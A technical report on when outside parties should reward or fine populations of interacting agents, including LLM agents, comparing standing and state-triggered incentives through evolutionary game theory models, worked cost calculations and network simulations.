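# When to intervene in a population of AI agents: standing incentives and state-triggered interventions

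## What does it mean to intervene according to the state of a population?

When many AI agents interact, the outcome can be bad for all of them even though each agent does the best it can for its owner. A regulator, platform or market operator may want a better outcome but have no say in how the agents work. It can still intervene by changing what the agents earn or which options they have, through a reward, a fine, a tax or a temporary halt. A standing incentive is an intervention that stays in force at all times. A state-triggered intervention applies only while the population as a whole meets a stated condition.

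Suppose a platform hosts 100 negotiating agents, each working for a different firm. In every deal, an agent can cooperate by describing its goods honestly or defect by hiding a fault. The platform cannot reprogram the agents, but it can find out which ones were honest and pay each of them 2 units per round from a budget. It could pay in every round, on a fixed schedule such as every second week, or only while the number of cooperators is at or below a threshold of 49.

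| Policy | Bill per round with 30 cooperators | Bill per round with 80 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Pay always | 60 | 160 |
| Pay every second week | 60 or 0, depending on the date | 160 or 0, depending on the date |
| Pay only at 49 cooperators or fewer | 60 | 0 |

All three rewards are conditional in the everyday sense, since an agent that hides a fault gets nothing. Only the triggered reward also depends on what the other 99 agents are doing. An honest agent earns 2 units when few agents are honest and nothing when many are. The scheduled reward varies only with the calendar. A control engineer would group it with the standing reward because neither uses feedback from the population.

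The literature uses the word "unconditional" in more than one sense. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) applies it to incentives that do not depend on the make-up of the population, which is the sense that matters for this question. The same overview also describes penalties that fall "unconditionally" on unsafe AI developers, meaning whether or not they had first pledged to act safely.

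To use a trigger, the platform must also know the number of cooperators in time to act on it, whereas it can delay a standing reward for weeks, if necessary, until it has proof of honesty. Theorists usually assume that this number is available. For instance, *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) treats it as known when the decision is made.

### The game the agents play

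The standard model of the platform's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each earn R (the reward), and two defectors each earn P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, use R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. With these values, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Yet two players who defect each earn 0, which is 1 less than if both had cooperated.

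If each of the 100 agents plays every other one, theorists call the population well-mixed. With k cooperators, a cooperator averages (2k − 101)/99 per game and a defector averages 2k/99. The defector is ahead by 101/99, or about 1.02, whether there are 5 cooperators or 95. A reward of 2 units for cooperating puts the cooperator ahead by 0.98.

### How a behaviour spreads

In evolutionary game theory the agents do not work out their best move. They imitate, and behaviour that earns more tends to spread. The usual copying rule comes from Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, who borrowed the Fermi function from statistical physics. At each step a randomly chosen agent compares its earnings with those of another and adopts the other's behaviour with probability

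p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other agent's earnings minus its own. The number β is the selection intensity, which fixes how strongly payoff differences decide who copies whom. Consider a cooperator looking at a defector who is 1.02 ahead. At β = 0 it copies the defector half the time, as it would anyone. At β = 0.1 the probability is 53%, at β = 1 it is 74%, and at β = 10 copying is all but certain. Han's overview describes weak selection as abundant in nature and strong selection as the predominant finding in social settings. The difference matters because the savings that Han and Tran-Thanh found for triggered rewards shrink as selection grows stronger.

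Because copying is partly random, a population without intervention eventually reaches fixation, where every agent has the same behaviour. If payoffs didn't affect copying, a new behaviour that started with one agent in a population of 100 would reach fixation 1% of the time. In the game above, at β = 0.1, defection spreads from one agent to a whole population of cooperators with a probability of nearly 10%, and cooperation spreads from one agent to a whole population of defectors with a probability of about four in a million.

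Once all agents behave the same way, copying has no effect, so change has to come from mutation, a small chance that an agent switches behaviour at random. Han and Tran-Thanh assume mutation is so rare that each mutant's behaviour either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next mutation. Under this assumption and without any reward, their population would spend about 0.004% of its time in full cooperation.

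### Basins and tipping points

Whether an intervention can ever end depends on where the population goes when left alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population always tends towards defection, and only chance moves it the other way. In other games, it can tend towards either of two states. One example is the Stag Hunt, which Traulsen and colleagues also studied. In this game R > T > P > S, so the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. If R, T, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and there are 20 agents, cooperators and defectors earn the same when there are 11 cooperators. Above 11 the population tends towards full cooperation, and below 11 towards full defection.

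The population states that lead to the same outcome form that outcome's basin of attraction, and the boundary between two basins is a tipping point. Full cooperation in the Stag Hunt is self-sustaining, meaning the population returns to it after a small disturbance without further intervention. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only full defection is self-sustaining.

A threshold differs from a tipping point because the platform chooses the threshold, here 49 cooperators, while the payoffs and the way the agents learn determine the tipping point. A platform that stops paying just beyond a tipping point can expect the agents to keep moving in the right direction. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point, so if payments stop at 49 cooperators, the fiftieth cooperator again earns 1.02 less than the defectors.

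### Two aims, and where the question came from

The outside party wants a certain level of cooperation while spending little. Han and Tran-Thanh therefore fix a required share of cooperation and look for the cheapest scheme that delivers it. A larger reward or a higher threshold raises cooperation, but the larger reward makes each paid round more expensive, and the higher threshold requires payments at numbers of cooperators that would otherwise get none. Even so, Han and Tran-Thanh found cases in which paying up to a higher threshold costs less in total. Stopping early can let defectors return, and the platform then has to pay again to restore cooperation.

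Their cost totals include payments only while the population is mixed, so even the policy of always paying adds no cost once all 100 agents cooperate. A real platform that had promised a standing reward would still owe 200 units a round. The two aims also leave out how well the agents and their owners fare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) identifies this gap in most models of this kind.

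Han, Tran-Thanh and Jennings first posed the problem in this form in a workshop paper, *The Cost of Interference in Evolving Systems* (2014), followed by a conference version, *The Cost of interference in evolving multiagent systems* (2015). Their examples were United Nations peacekeeping and the management of wildlife habitats, where an outsider with limited resources has to decide when to step in and how much to spend.

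They distinguish the problem from two established traditions. One studies closed games with no outsider. In the other, mechanism design, a designer writes the rules and penalties so that nobody gains by straying from the desired behaviour. Han and Tran-Thanh later also contrasted it with work on controlling networks, where the controller selects certain agents and dictates their actions. On the platform, mechanism design would mean rewriting the terms for all deals, and network control would mean running some of the agents directly.

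State-triggered intervention is closer to mechanism design than they suggest. Mechanism designers do not control anyone's actions either, and a published promise to pay whenever fewer than half the agents cooperate is itself a small mechanism. The clearer difference is that here the game already exists, the budget is limited, and the agents drift towards actions that have earned high payoffs instead of calculating an equilibrium.

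### From imitation to AI agents

Some of this applies quite directly to AI agents. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people already select among AI systems, both by training models on human feedback and by favouring some models over others. An operator who sees a rival's negotiating agent do well and copies its configuration is roughly following the Fermi rule.

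Agents can also copy one another. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave groups of five language-model agents written instruction files, called skills, which the agents could revise or copy from a peer over 49 rounds. By the end, the five skills in use in a group running GPT-OSS-120B descended from an average of one first revision, compared with 4.83 among agents that could not see each other. That looks a lot like fixation, although skills with a common ancestor can still differ. The agents also worked on separate tasks, so the value of a skill did not depend on how many others used it, whereas the value of cooperating can depend on how many others cooperate.

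The decision to copy fits the theory less well. In a simpler test, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Agents running on GPT-OSS-20B did follow payoffs when they copied. In 93% of comparable cases, the option they copied from a peer beat the best one they had found alone. But all three models that Jha and colleagues tested explored too little or spent their budget deliberating, and they earned an estimated 30 to 52% less per token than the same models working alone (only the largest of these drops was statistically clear). Models also differed in how often they copied. In the experiment with skills, one copied in 8% of rounds and another in 36%.

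Many agents will learn from their own results instead of anyone else's, and this changes how large a reward has to be. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves that under copying rules such as Fermi's, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half if every defector out-earns every cooperator and mutation favours neither behaviour. The share can exceed one half when agents learn from their own payoffs.

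A public goods game, in which the group multiplies all contributions and shares the total equally, shows how much the required reward can depend on the way agents choose. Suppose eight agents can each contribute 1 unit and the multiplier is 6. A contributor gets back 0.75 of its own unit, so contributing lowers its payoff by 0.25, and a reward slightly above 0.25 is enough for an agent that compares its two options. For an agent that copies high earners, the reward has to exceed 1, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and each defector therefore ends up 1 unit ahead of each contributor. In the platform's Prisoner's Dilemma, the two figures are 1 and 1.02, too close to show the difference.

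Selection intensity, β, has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Under the Fermi rule, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so higher stakes make copying more predictable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. These results make it hard to believe that one value of β would fit all five models. The experiment rescaled the whole game, so it does not measure how the models respond to a bonus for cooperating.

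A human-like level of cooperation also does not show how agents will react to an intervention. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played earlier. The model that came closest to human behaviour reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off in cooperation. But its agents responded to their neighbours by different rules than people did, and on a regular grid their individual cooperation rates varied less than half as much as people's.

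The assumption of rare, independent mutation may be the one that applies least well to AI agents. In language-model populations, new behaviour comes from rewritten text and random sampling, according to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), and it need not appear in one agent at a time. Han, Leibo and colleagues add that AI systems can change their behaviour very quickly and that agents with the same owner may act in concert. Under the Fermi rule, the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step, so a platform watching for 49 cooperators will always see that count before the number moves past it. But if one firm runs 40 of the 100 agents, a single update can take the count from 70 to 30 between two readings, skipping 49.

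## When is it cheaper to reward cooperation only while it is rare?

In the standard model, rewarding cooperation only while it is rare saves money if agents copy one another almost at random. If they reliably copy whoever earns more, such a reward can cost many times as much as one that always applies. Han and Tran-Thanh set up the calculation, and later theorems made parts of it exact. The model leaves out sudden jumps, such as one firm's agents all switching at once. It also lets every agent meet every other, so networks need a separate analysis.

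### A walk along the number of cooperators

The state of a population of N agents is its number of cooperators, k. At each step one agent compares its earnings with another's and may copy it, so k rises by one, falls by one or stays put. Write D_k for a cooperator's average earnings minus a defector's when there are k cooperators, including any reward. The Fermi rule then gives the probabilities of a rise and a fall:

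up(k) = (k/N) × ((N − k)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−βD_k))

down(k) = (k/N) × ((N − k)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(βD_k))

The sum of up(k) and down(k) is always k(N − k)/N², so payoffs affect only the direction in which k changes, not how often it changes. The ratio up(k)/down(k) is e^(βD_k). On the platform with 100 negotiating agents, D_k is −1.02 without a reward and 0.98 with a reward of 2.

Once k reaches 0 or N, nothing happens until a mutation puts a single cooperator among defectors or a single defector among cooperators. Han and Tran-Thanh assume that each case is equally likely. They collect the probabilities of moving between the mixed states, those with 1 to N − 1 cooperators, in a matrix U. The entry n_ik of the matrix (I − U)^(−1) is then the expected number of steps that a population starting with i cooperators spends at k cooperators before one behaviour takes over. If the outside party pays out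 θ_k in total at each step with k cooperators, its expected cost is

EC = ½ × Σ (n_1k + n_(N−1)k) × θ_k, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

The scheme Han and Tran-Thanh study most closely pays each cooperator θ while k is at or below a threshold t, so the total payment θ_k is kθ up to the threshold and zero above it. With t = N − 1, the reward applies in every mixed state. They call this policy FULL-INVEST and point out that earlier models of institutional reward considered only this policy.

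### Long-run cooperation depends on one sum

The share of time that the population spends in full cooperation turns out to depend on very little. Let ρ_C be the probability that a single cooperator's behaviour takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D the probability that a single defector's takes over a population of cooperators. For a walk that moves one step at a time,

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ Π down(k)/up(k)),

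where the product runs over k from 1 to i and the sum over i from 1 to N − 1. The formula for ρ_D is the mirror image. When one is divided by the other, everything cancels except a single product:

ρ_C/ρ_D = Π up(k)/down(k) = e^(β × ΣD_k).

(Han and Tran-Thanh print the two step probabilities the wrong way round in this derivation, but their result is right.) Mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, so the long-run share of cooperation is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). It depends on the payments only through the sum of the D_k, and a payment of θ_k shared among k cooperators adds θ_k/k to D_k. All that matters about a payment scheme is therefore

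G = Σ θ_k/k.

To achieve a share ω of cooperation, the scheme must satisfy

G ≥ (1/β) × ln(ω/(1 − ω)) + N(T + P − R − S)/2 + (R − P).

G is the sum, over all the mixed states, of the reward promised to each cooperator. It is not an amount of money, and it counts every mixed state equally, however long the population spends there. Promising 4 units at one number of cooperators has the same effect on long-run cooperation as promising 2 units at each of two different numbers. For a fixed reward up to a threshold, G is tθ.

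With N = 100, R = 1, T = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the last two terms of the bound come to 101, which is the G needed for 50% cooperation at any positive β. At β = 0.1, 99% cooperation requires a G of about 147, so a reward of 5 needs a threshold of at least 30, and a reward of 40 needs a threshold of at least 4. At this β, a reward of 1 can bring cooperation to 40% if the threshold is at least 97, but not to 50%, because that would require a threshold of 101 and there are only 99 mixed states.

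The platform's own policy does poorly on this test. Paying 2 units when there are 49 or fewer cooperators gives a G of 98 and, at β = 0.1, long-run cooperation of about 43%. Paying 2 units in every mixed state gives a G of 198 and cooperation above 99.99%. To reach 99% with the same reward, the platform would need a threshold of 74.

Selection intensity, β, appears only in the first term of the bound. For a target above one half, the logarithm in that term is positive, so the required G falls as β rises. For example, 99% cooperation takes a G of about 560 at β = 0.01 and about 106 at β = 1. For a target below one half, the required G rises with β. Han and Tran-Thanh first describe this inconsistently, saying that the bound both rises and falls for targets below one half, but their later passage on the threshold scheme agrees with the formula.

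### Where to stop paying

Schemes with the same G can differ greatly in cost. When copying is nearly random, the population is expected to spend N²/(k(N − k)) steps with k cooperators. Promising each of them one extra unit per step therefore costs an expected N²/(N − k). With 100 agents, this is 101 units at one cooperator, 200 at 50 cooperators and 10,000 at 99. States with few defectors are expensive because the outside party pays almost everyone while it waits for the last defector to disappear.

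This favours a low threshold, while the cost of paying again when defectors return favours a high one. Han and Tran-Thanh computed the cheapest threshold numerically for 100 agents. For β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it lay between the extremes. Larger rewards lowered it, and more ambitious targets raised it. A wide range of other thresholds also cost less than paying in every mixed state, and the range was wider at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. At β = 1, paying in every mixed state was cheapest.

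They attribute the savings to cooperators maintaining their own abundance once they make up about 90% of the population, which is only loosely true. At 90 cooperators out of 100, a defector still earns 1.02 more than a cooperator. At β = 0.1, this advantage has so little effect that 47% of the changes in k are still upward when nobody is paid, and the last ten defectors often disappear by chance. At β = 1, only 27% of the changes are upward, so the defectors are much less likely to disappear this way.

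The comparison is also flawed because Han and Tran-Thanh hold the reward per cooperator fixed and vary only the threshold. A reward of 5 in every mixed state has a G of 495, more than three times what 99% cooperation requires at β = 0.1. Some of the saving from a lower threshold may therefore come from no longer paying for cooperation above the 99% target. An outside party that could choose both the reward and the threshold could still reach that target by paying 1.48 in every mixed state. A fairer test would compare schemes with the same G.

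### Three agents by hand

The smallest population that allows such a test has three agents. The following example is this report's own calculation. With the same payoffs, a defector is ahead by 2 whether there are one or two cooperators, and 50% cooperation takes a G of 4. The outside party can reach it in two ways:

- pay 2 to each cooperator in both mixed states, so that G = 2 + 2;
- pay 4 to the cooperator when there is only one, and nothing when there are two, so that G = 4 + 0.

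In either mixed state, the number of cooperators changes with probability 2/9 per step, so the population stays in that state for 4.5 steps on average.

Under the first policy, the reward exactly cancels the defectors' advantage, so each change is equally likely to raise or lower the number of cooperators. Half of all changes make everyone the same, which ends the mixed period. The population therefore makes an average of two stays in mixed states, each lasting 4.5 steps on average. The expected total of 9 steps is divided equally between the two mixed states. The outside party pays 2 per step in one state and 4 per step in the other, so its expected cost is 4.5 × 2 + 4.5 × 4 = 27, whatever the value of β.

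Under the second policy, a lone cooperator is ahead by 2 because of the reward, so the next change is probably upward. With two cooperators there is no reward, the defector is ahead by 2, and the next change is probably downward. Either way, the likely change leads to the other mixed state. A change ends the mixed period with probability only 1/(1 + e^(2β)), so the average number of stays is 1 + e^(2β). The population spends half of this time with one cooperator, at 4 units per step, and the expected cost is

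4 × ½ × 4.5 × (1 + e^(2β)) = 9(1 + e^(2β)).

| Selection intensity | Pay 2 in both mixed states | Pay 4 only at one cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 27 | 20.0 |
| β = 0.35 | 27 | 27 |
| β = 1 | 27 | 75.5 |

The triggered policy always costs less per step, at an average of 2 units against 3. At β = 0.1 it also costs less in total, because the mixed period lasts about 10 steps, hardly longer than the 9 steps under the other policy. At β = 1 the mixed period under the triggered policy lasts almost 38 steps. Cooperation rises while the reward is on and falls again when it is off, and this cycle lasts longer the more closely agents follow payoffs.

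### The same test with 100 agents

The effect is much larger in a larger population. For schemes that give exactly 50% cooperation in the platform's game, the expected cost works out as

EC = θN² × Σ (e^(ku) + e^((k−1)u)) / (2(N − k)), summed over k from 1 to t,

where u is β times the cooperators' lead while the reward lasts. The costs in the next table, also this report's own calculation, come from this formula. Every row has a G of 101.

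| Policy | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1.02 in every mixed state | 52,800 | 52,800 | 52,800 |
| Pay 1.05 at 96 cooperators or fewer | 36,000 | 44,200 | 429,000 |
| Pay 2.06 at 49 cooperators or fewer | 18,800 | 551,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

At β = 0.01, paying only while cooperators are in the minority costs almost two thirds less than paying in every mixed state. The exact threshold hardly matters, since any threshold from 1 to 49 costs between about 17,600 and 19,000. At β = 0.1, the same policy costs ten times as much as paying in every mixed state. The cheapest threshold is then 96, which saves 16%. This fits Han and Tran-Thanh's finding that some intermediate threshold is best at β = 0.1, but the saving is much more modest, and a policy that keeps paying until there are 96 cooperators hardly rewards cooperation only while it is rare. It saves money by not paying in the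 three most expensive states, which account for 35% of the total cost in the first row.

The trigger at 49 costs the same as the first policy when β is about 0.04. At that value, a cooperator that looks at a better-paid defector copies it 51% of the time. So for this game and target, a trigger at the halfway mark saves money only if agents barely respond to payoffs.

In the model, the 50% in these calculations means that everyone cooperates half the time and nobody does the other half. But with the trigger at 49 and β = 0.1, the population first spends about 14,000 steps in mixed states, mostly near the threshold, compared with about 1,000 when the reward applies in every mixed state. If the platform would be content with roughly half its agents being honest at any given time, it wants this long mixed period, and the relevant figure is the cost per step, which is about 38 units with the trigger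 and 51 without it.

### What the later theorems establish

For rewards paid in every mixed state, the cost stays within fixed limits at any selection intensity. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, proved this for the public goods game and for the Donation Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b. The platform's game is a Donation Game with b = 2 and c = 1. In both games the defectors' advantage is the same at every number of cooperators, which is what makes exact formulas possible. Writing H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), they showed that

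(N²θ/2) × (H + 1/(N − 1)) ≤ EC ≤ N(N − 1)θ × (H + 1).

For 100 agents the cost lies between about 25,900 and 61,200 times the reward. It grows with population size roughly as N² ln N.

Paying only below a threshold removes the upper limit on cost. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, solved the extreme case in which the outside party pays only when there is a single cooperator. They proved that the cost grows without limit as β does, provided the reward is larger than the defectors' advantage. A reward meant to bring cooperation to one half is always larger, because it has to make up for the defectors' advantage in all N − 1 mixed states while applying in only one of them. The rapid growth in the three-agent example therefore occurs in larger populations too.

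Duong and Han also proved that, when rewards are paid in every mixed state, the smallest reward that meets the target is the cheapest only up to a critical selection intensity, β*. Beyond β*, the total cost rises with the size of the reward, then falls, then rises again. They call this change a phase transition. In a Donation Game with b = 1.8 and c = 1, β* is 5.75 for three agents and 3.04 for 50 agents. With three agents, β = 10 and a target of 70%, the smallest sufficient reward is 1.94 and leads to a total cost of 26.4, whereas a reward of 2.16 lowers the total to 25.6. The smaller reward costs more in total because it leaves the two behaviours almost equally successful, so the population takes longer to settle on one.

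When the reward applies only at a single cooperator, there is no such transition. Duong and colleagues showed that the cost then always rises with the reward, so the smallest sufficient one is best. They conjecture that the transition appears only above some critical threshold. In their simulations with three and four agents it appeared only when the reward applied in every mixed state, and they could not prove the conjecture for larger populations. (Both papers say in their text that the reward needed for a target above one half rises with β. Their formulas show that it falls.)

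Whether rewards or fines are cheaper depends on the target level of cooperation. In Duong and Han's model, fining a defector θ costs the outside party as much as paying a cooperator θ and has the same effect on the difference in earnings, so the cheaper option is the one that applies to fewer agents. When θ is smaller than the defectors' advantage, most agents are defectors and rewards are cheaper. Fines are cheaper when θ is larger. Below the critical selection intensities, rewards are therefore cheaper for reaching a target under 50%, and fines for a higher one. The model treats every fine as an expense, so the comparison would be different for a platform that keeps the money from its fines.

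An outside party that can count cooperators can also switch between rewarding them and fining defectors. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) analysed a policy that at each step either rewards all cooperators or fines all defectors, whichever is cheaper. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, the policy uses rewards while cooperators are in the minority and fines once they are in the majority. They proved that this policy never costs more than using only rewards or only fines.

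The result on switching between rewards and fines may be the most useful in the series for someone choosing a policy. The outside party watches the state of the population, as it does with a triggered reward, but uses it only to choose between the two incentives. Defectors are always under pressure, so there is no threshold for the population to circle around. In the platform's game, an incentive of 1.02 applied this way gives 50% cooperation at an expected cost of about 14,000, calculated by the same method as in the table above. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of rewards alone, and it is the same at every β. The saving depends on fines costing about as much to impose as rewards. When one type of incentive is more than N − 1 times as efficient as the other, it is best to use that type alone.

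### Games in which the advantage varies

In many games the defectors' advantage changes with the number of cooperators. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* extends the analysis to these games, again for incentives that apply in every mixed state. One example is the collective-risk game, a common model of climate action. Each member of a group has an endowment and can contribute a fixed part of it. If too few contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses what they have left.

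Exact results are available only in the two limits of β. As β approaches zero, the expected cost of a reward approaches N²θH in all of these games, because payoffs no longer influence anyone. As β approaches infinity, the expected cost approaches N²θ in the collective-risk game, provided the reward is large enough that cooperators earn more than defectors no matter how many cooperators there are.

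For values in between, the authors relied on simulations. They varied r from 0.01 to 0.9 in a collective-risk game with 20 agents and groups of five, in which at least two members had to contribute. The rise, fall and second rise in cost became more pronounced as the risk increased. In the Hawk–Dove game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's opponent, the cost of rewards rose with their size. In the Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to do the same, the cost rose to a peak, fell sharply and then levelled off. The authors suggest that incentives become less necessary there once most agents cooperate. A trigger should be most useful in that situation, but these theorems do not cover triggered rewards in the Stag Hunt or the collective-risk game.

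### How far the assumptions can be trusted

All the cost results up to 2024 rest on assumptions about how each mixed period begins. Most assume that it is equally likely to start with a lone cooperator or a lone defector. This is exact when long-run cooperation is 50%, as in the examples above. With an effective reward, however, the population cooperates most of the time, so most mutants are defectors. The analysis of 2×2 games therefore weights the two starting points by how often they occur. Under strong selection and with a reward that puts cooperators ahead, assuming equal likelihood gives a cost of N²θ(1 + H)/2, while the corrected formula gives N²θ. For 100 agents, the older figure is about three times too high because it gives too much weight to periods that start with a lone cooperator.

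The assumption of rare mutation is harder to satisfy with a trigger than without one. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites a rule of thumb that mutation is rare enough if its rate is below 1/(N ln N), which for 100 agents is about 0.002, or one mutation every 460 steps. But the platform's population takes about 1,000 steps on average to settle when the reward applies in every mixed state, and about 14,000 with the trigger at 49 and β = 0.1. Many mutants disappear within a few hundred steps, often before the next one arrives, but a mutant whose behaviour spreads can keep the population mixed for much longer than the average, and new mutants would keep arriving in the meantime. The approximation requires all agents to behave alike most of the time, so with this kind of trigger mutations would have to be tens of thousands of steps apart. Duong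 and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that other studies have found it to work well beyond very small mutation rates, but a population that stays near a threshold is an especially hard case for it.

The 2024 paper also simulates six agents with higher mutation rates. When the reward was paid only while there was exactly one cooperator, more mutation lowered the cost, perhaps because random switches helped move the population out of that state. When the reward was paid in every mixed state, more mutation also lowered the cost under weak selection, but the pattern was irregular under strong selection. These simulations also counted costs only until all agents behaved alike.

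All these papers assume that whoever intervenes knows the exact number of cooperators. A plain reward in every mixed state makes little use of that number, but a trigger at 49 cooperators and the switch from rewards to fines depend on it entirely. Any error or delay in the count therefore weakens the case for those two schemes.

Stopping the count when one behaviour takes over can also distort the choice of reward. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) optimised for high welfare instead of low cost, defining welfare as the agents' total earnings minus the outside party's spending. They found that the reward with the lowest cost often does not produce the highest welfare. They also proved that if each unit spent raises a cooperator's earnings by exactly one unit, welfare has a single peak as the reward increases and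 declines beyond it.

But the agents' total earnings, like the total cost, are counted only while the population is mixed. A reward that quickly leads to full cooperation gives a low total because the count stops just when the agents begin to earn the most. The total is highest where neither behaviour has much of an advantage and the population stays mixed for longest, so it is a poor guide to how well the agents would fare over a longer period.

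The same cut-off understates the cost of rewards without a trigger, because it leaves out the 102 units that a platform with a standing reward of 1.02 pays at every step of full cooperation. Suppose that 100,000 steps pass between the end of one mixed period and the next mutation, which is long enough for the assumption of rare mutation to be reasonable. At 50% cooperation, the standing reward then costs an average of 5.1 million units in each of these intervals, on top of the 52,800 in the table. At β = 0.1, the trigger at 49 costs 551,000 units during the mixed period and nothing between mixed periods, so it is much cheaper when these intervals are counted. At β = 1 the comparison has no practical meaning, because with the trigger at 49 the first mixed period would in effect never end.

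## Should the trigger watch the whole population or each agent's neighbours?

A neighbourhood trigger tends to be cheaper when a single remaining defector can undo cooperation, because payments then have to continue until the last defector is gone. A trigger based on a count across the whole population can be cheaper when the desired behaviour continues by itself after a short period of payments. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, either trigger can lead to less cooperation than making no payments. These findings come from simulations in which agents interact only with their neighbours.

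### The same count with opposite outcomes

Suppose 16 agents sit on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap round, so each agent has four neighbours. Two cooperators who play each other earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. After each round, every agent copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. In both grids below, half the agents cooperate (C) and half defect (D).

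```
One cluster        Scattered

C C D D            C D C D
C C D D            D C D C
C C D D            C D C D
C C D D            D C D C
```

In the left-hand grid, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while each defector has one and earns 1.8. The defectors copy the cooperators, so everyone cooperates after one round. In the right-hand grid, each cooperator has only defecting neighbours and earns nothing, while each defector earns 7.2, so everyone defects after one round.

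A platform that pays 5 units to every cooperator while at most half the agents cooperate would spend 40 units on either grid without changing the outcome. Cooperation spreads anyway on the left grid, and on the right grid a cooperator who receives the 5 units still earns less than a defector, who earns 7.2. If the platform instead paid 8 units, but only to cooperators with at most two cooperating neighbours, it would spend nothing on the left grid and 64 units on the right, and everyone would cooperate on both.

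### What the rules depend on

Researchers have compared three kinds of rule for deciding which cooperators to pay:

- **Global count:** pay every cooperator while the number of cooperators in the whole population is at or below a threshold.
- **Neighbourhood:** pay a cooperator while the number or share of its neighbours who cooperate is at or below a threshold.
- **Connections:** pay a cooperator if it has enough connections compared with the best-connected agent.

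Paying agents according to their connections is a standing incentive for a selected group, because the network stays fixed while behaviour changes. A rule based on an agent's neighbours is state-triggered, but each agent has its own trigger.

### The regular grid

*Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) compared global and neighbourhood rules on a 100 by 100 grid of agents, using the payoffs above. Each agent started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Each simulation ran for 200 generations of one round of play and copying, and the results are averages over 50 runs. There was no mutation, so payments ended permanently once all agents behaved alike.

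With a reward of 4.5 and a global threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%, the population went through the same kind of cycle that makes triggers expensive in well-mixed populations. High cooperation required a threshold above about 85%, which meant paying almost all the time. Agents on this grid always copied the highest earner, which is close to the worst case for a global trigger.

The neighbourhood rule worked best with a threshold of three, where the outside party pays every cooperator that has at least one defecting neighbour. The whole population soon cooperated, and the total cost fell as cooperation spread because cooperators with no defecting neighbours received nothing. With a threshold of four, the outside party pays all cooperators, so the cost rises with their number. With a threshold of two or less, the population settled into a mix of cooperators and defectors that needed payments in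 every generation.

Han and colleagues also tried a version in which agents copied one another using the Fermi rule, with a selection intensity of about 3.3 and a reward of 3. In a typical run, the neighbourhood rule cost 220,000 units, while paying every cooperator cost 2.1 million.

The reward θ has to be large enough to convert a defector surrounded by cooperators. If b is the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, this defector earns 4b. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + θ, so the defector switches only if θ exceeds 4b − 3, which is 4.2 when b is 1.8. A reward above that threshold is enough if the outside party pays all cooperators. Under the neighbourhood rule, the population can also get stuck in patterns where a paid cooperator borders two defectors and earns only 2 + θ, so the reward must be at least 4b − 2, or 5.2. For rewards between 4.2 and 5.2,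 paying all cooperators cost less.

Han and colleagues tested rules that need more detailed information. These rules use every agent's earnings to pay each cooperator just enough to keep it ahead of its best-paid defecting neighbour, but they were only slightly cheaper than the neighbourhood rule.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* repeated the grid simulations and found that, as in well-mixed populations, the reward that minimised cost did not maximise welfare. With a neighbourhood threshold of three, cost was lowest at a reward of about 2.6, while welfare was highest at about 3.0. One likely reason is that a larger reward brings full cooperation sooner, so everyone earns well for more of the 50 simulated generations.

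### Networks with hubs

On the grid, every agent has four neighbours. In many real networks, most agents have few connections and a handful, called hubs, have many. Theorists model this with scale-free networks. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) simulates two types, each with 5,000 agents and an average of four connections per agent. In the Barabási–Albert type, new agents link to agents that already have many connections. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin type, each new agent links to both ends of an existing connection. This creates triangles, so the second type is highly clustered, meaning that an agent's partners are often partners of each other.

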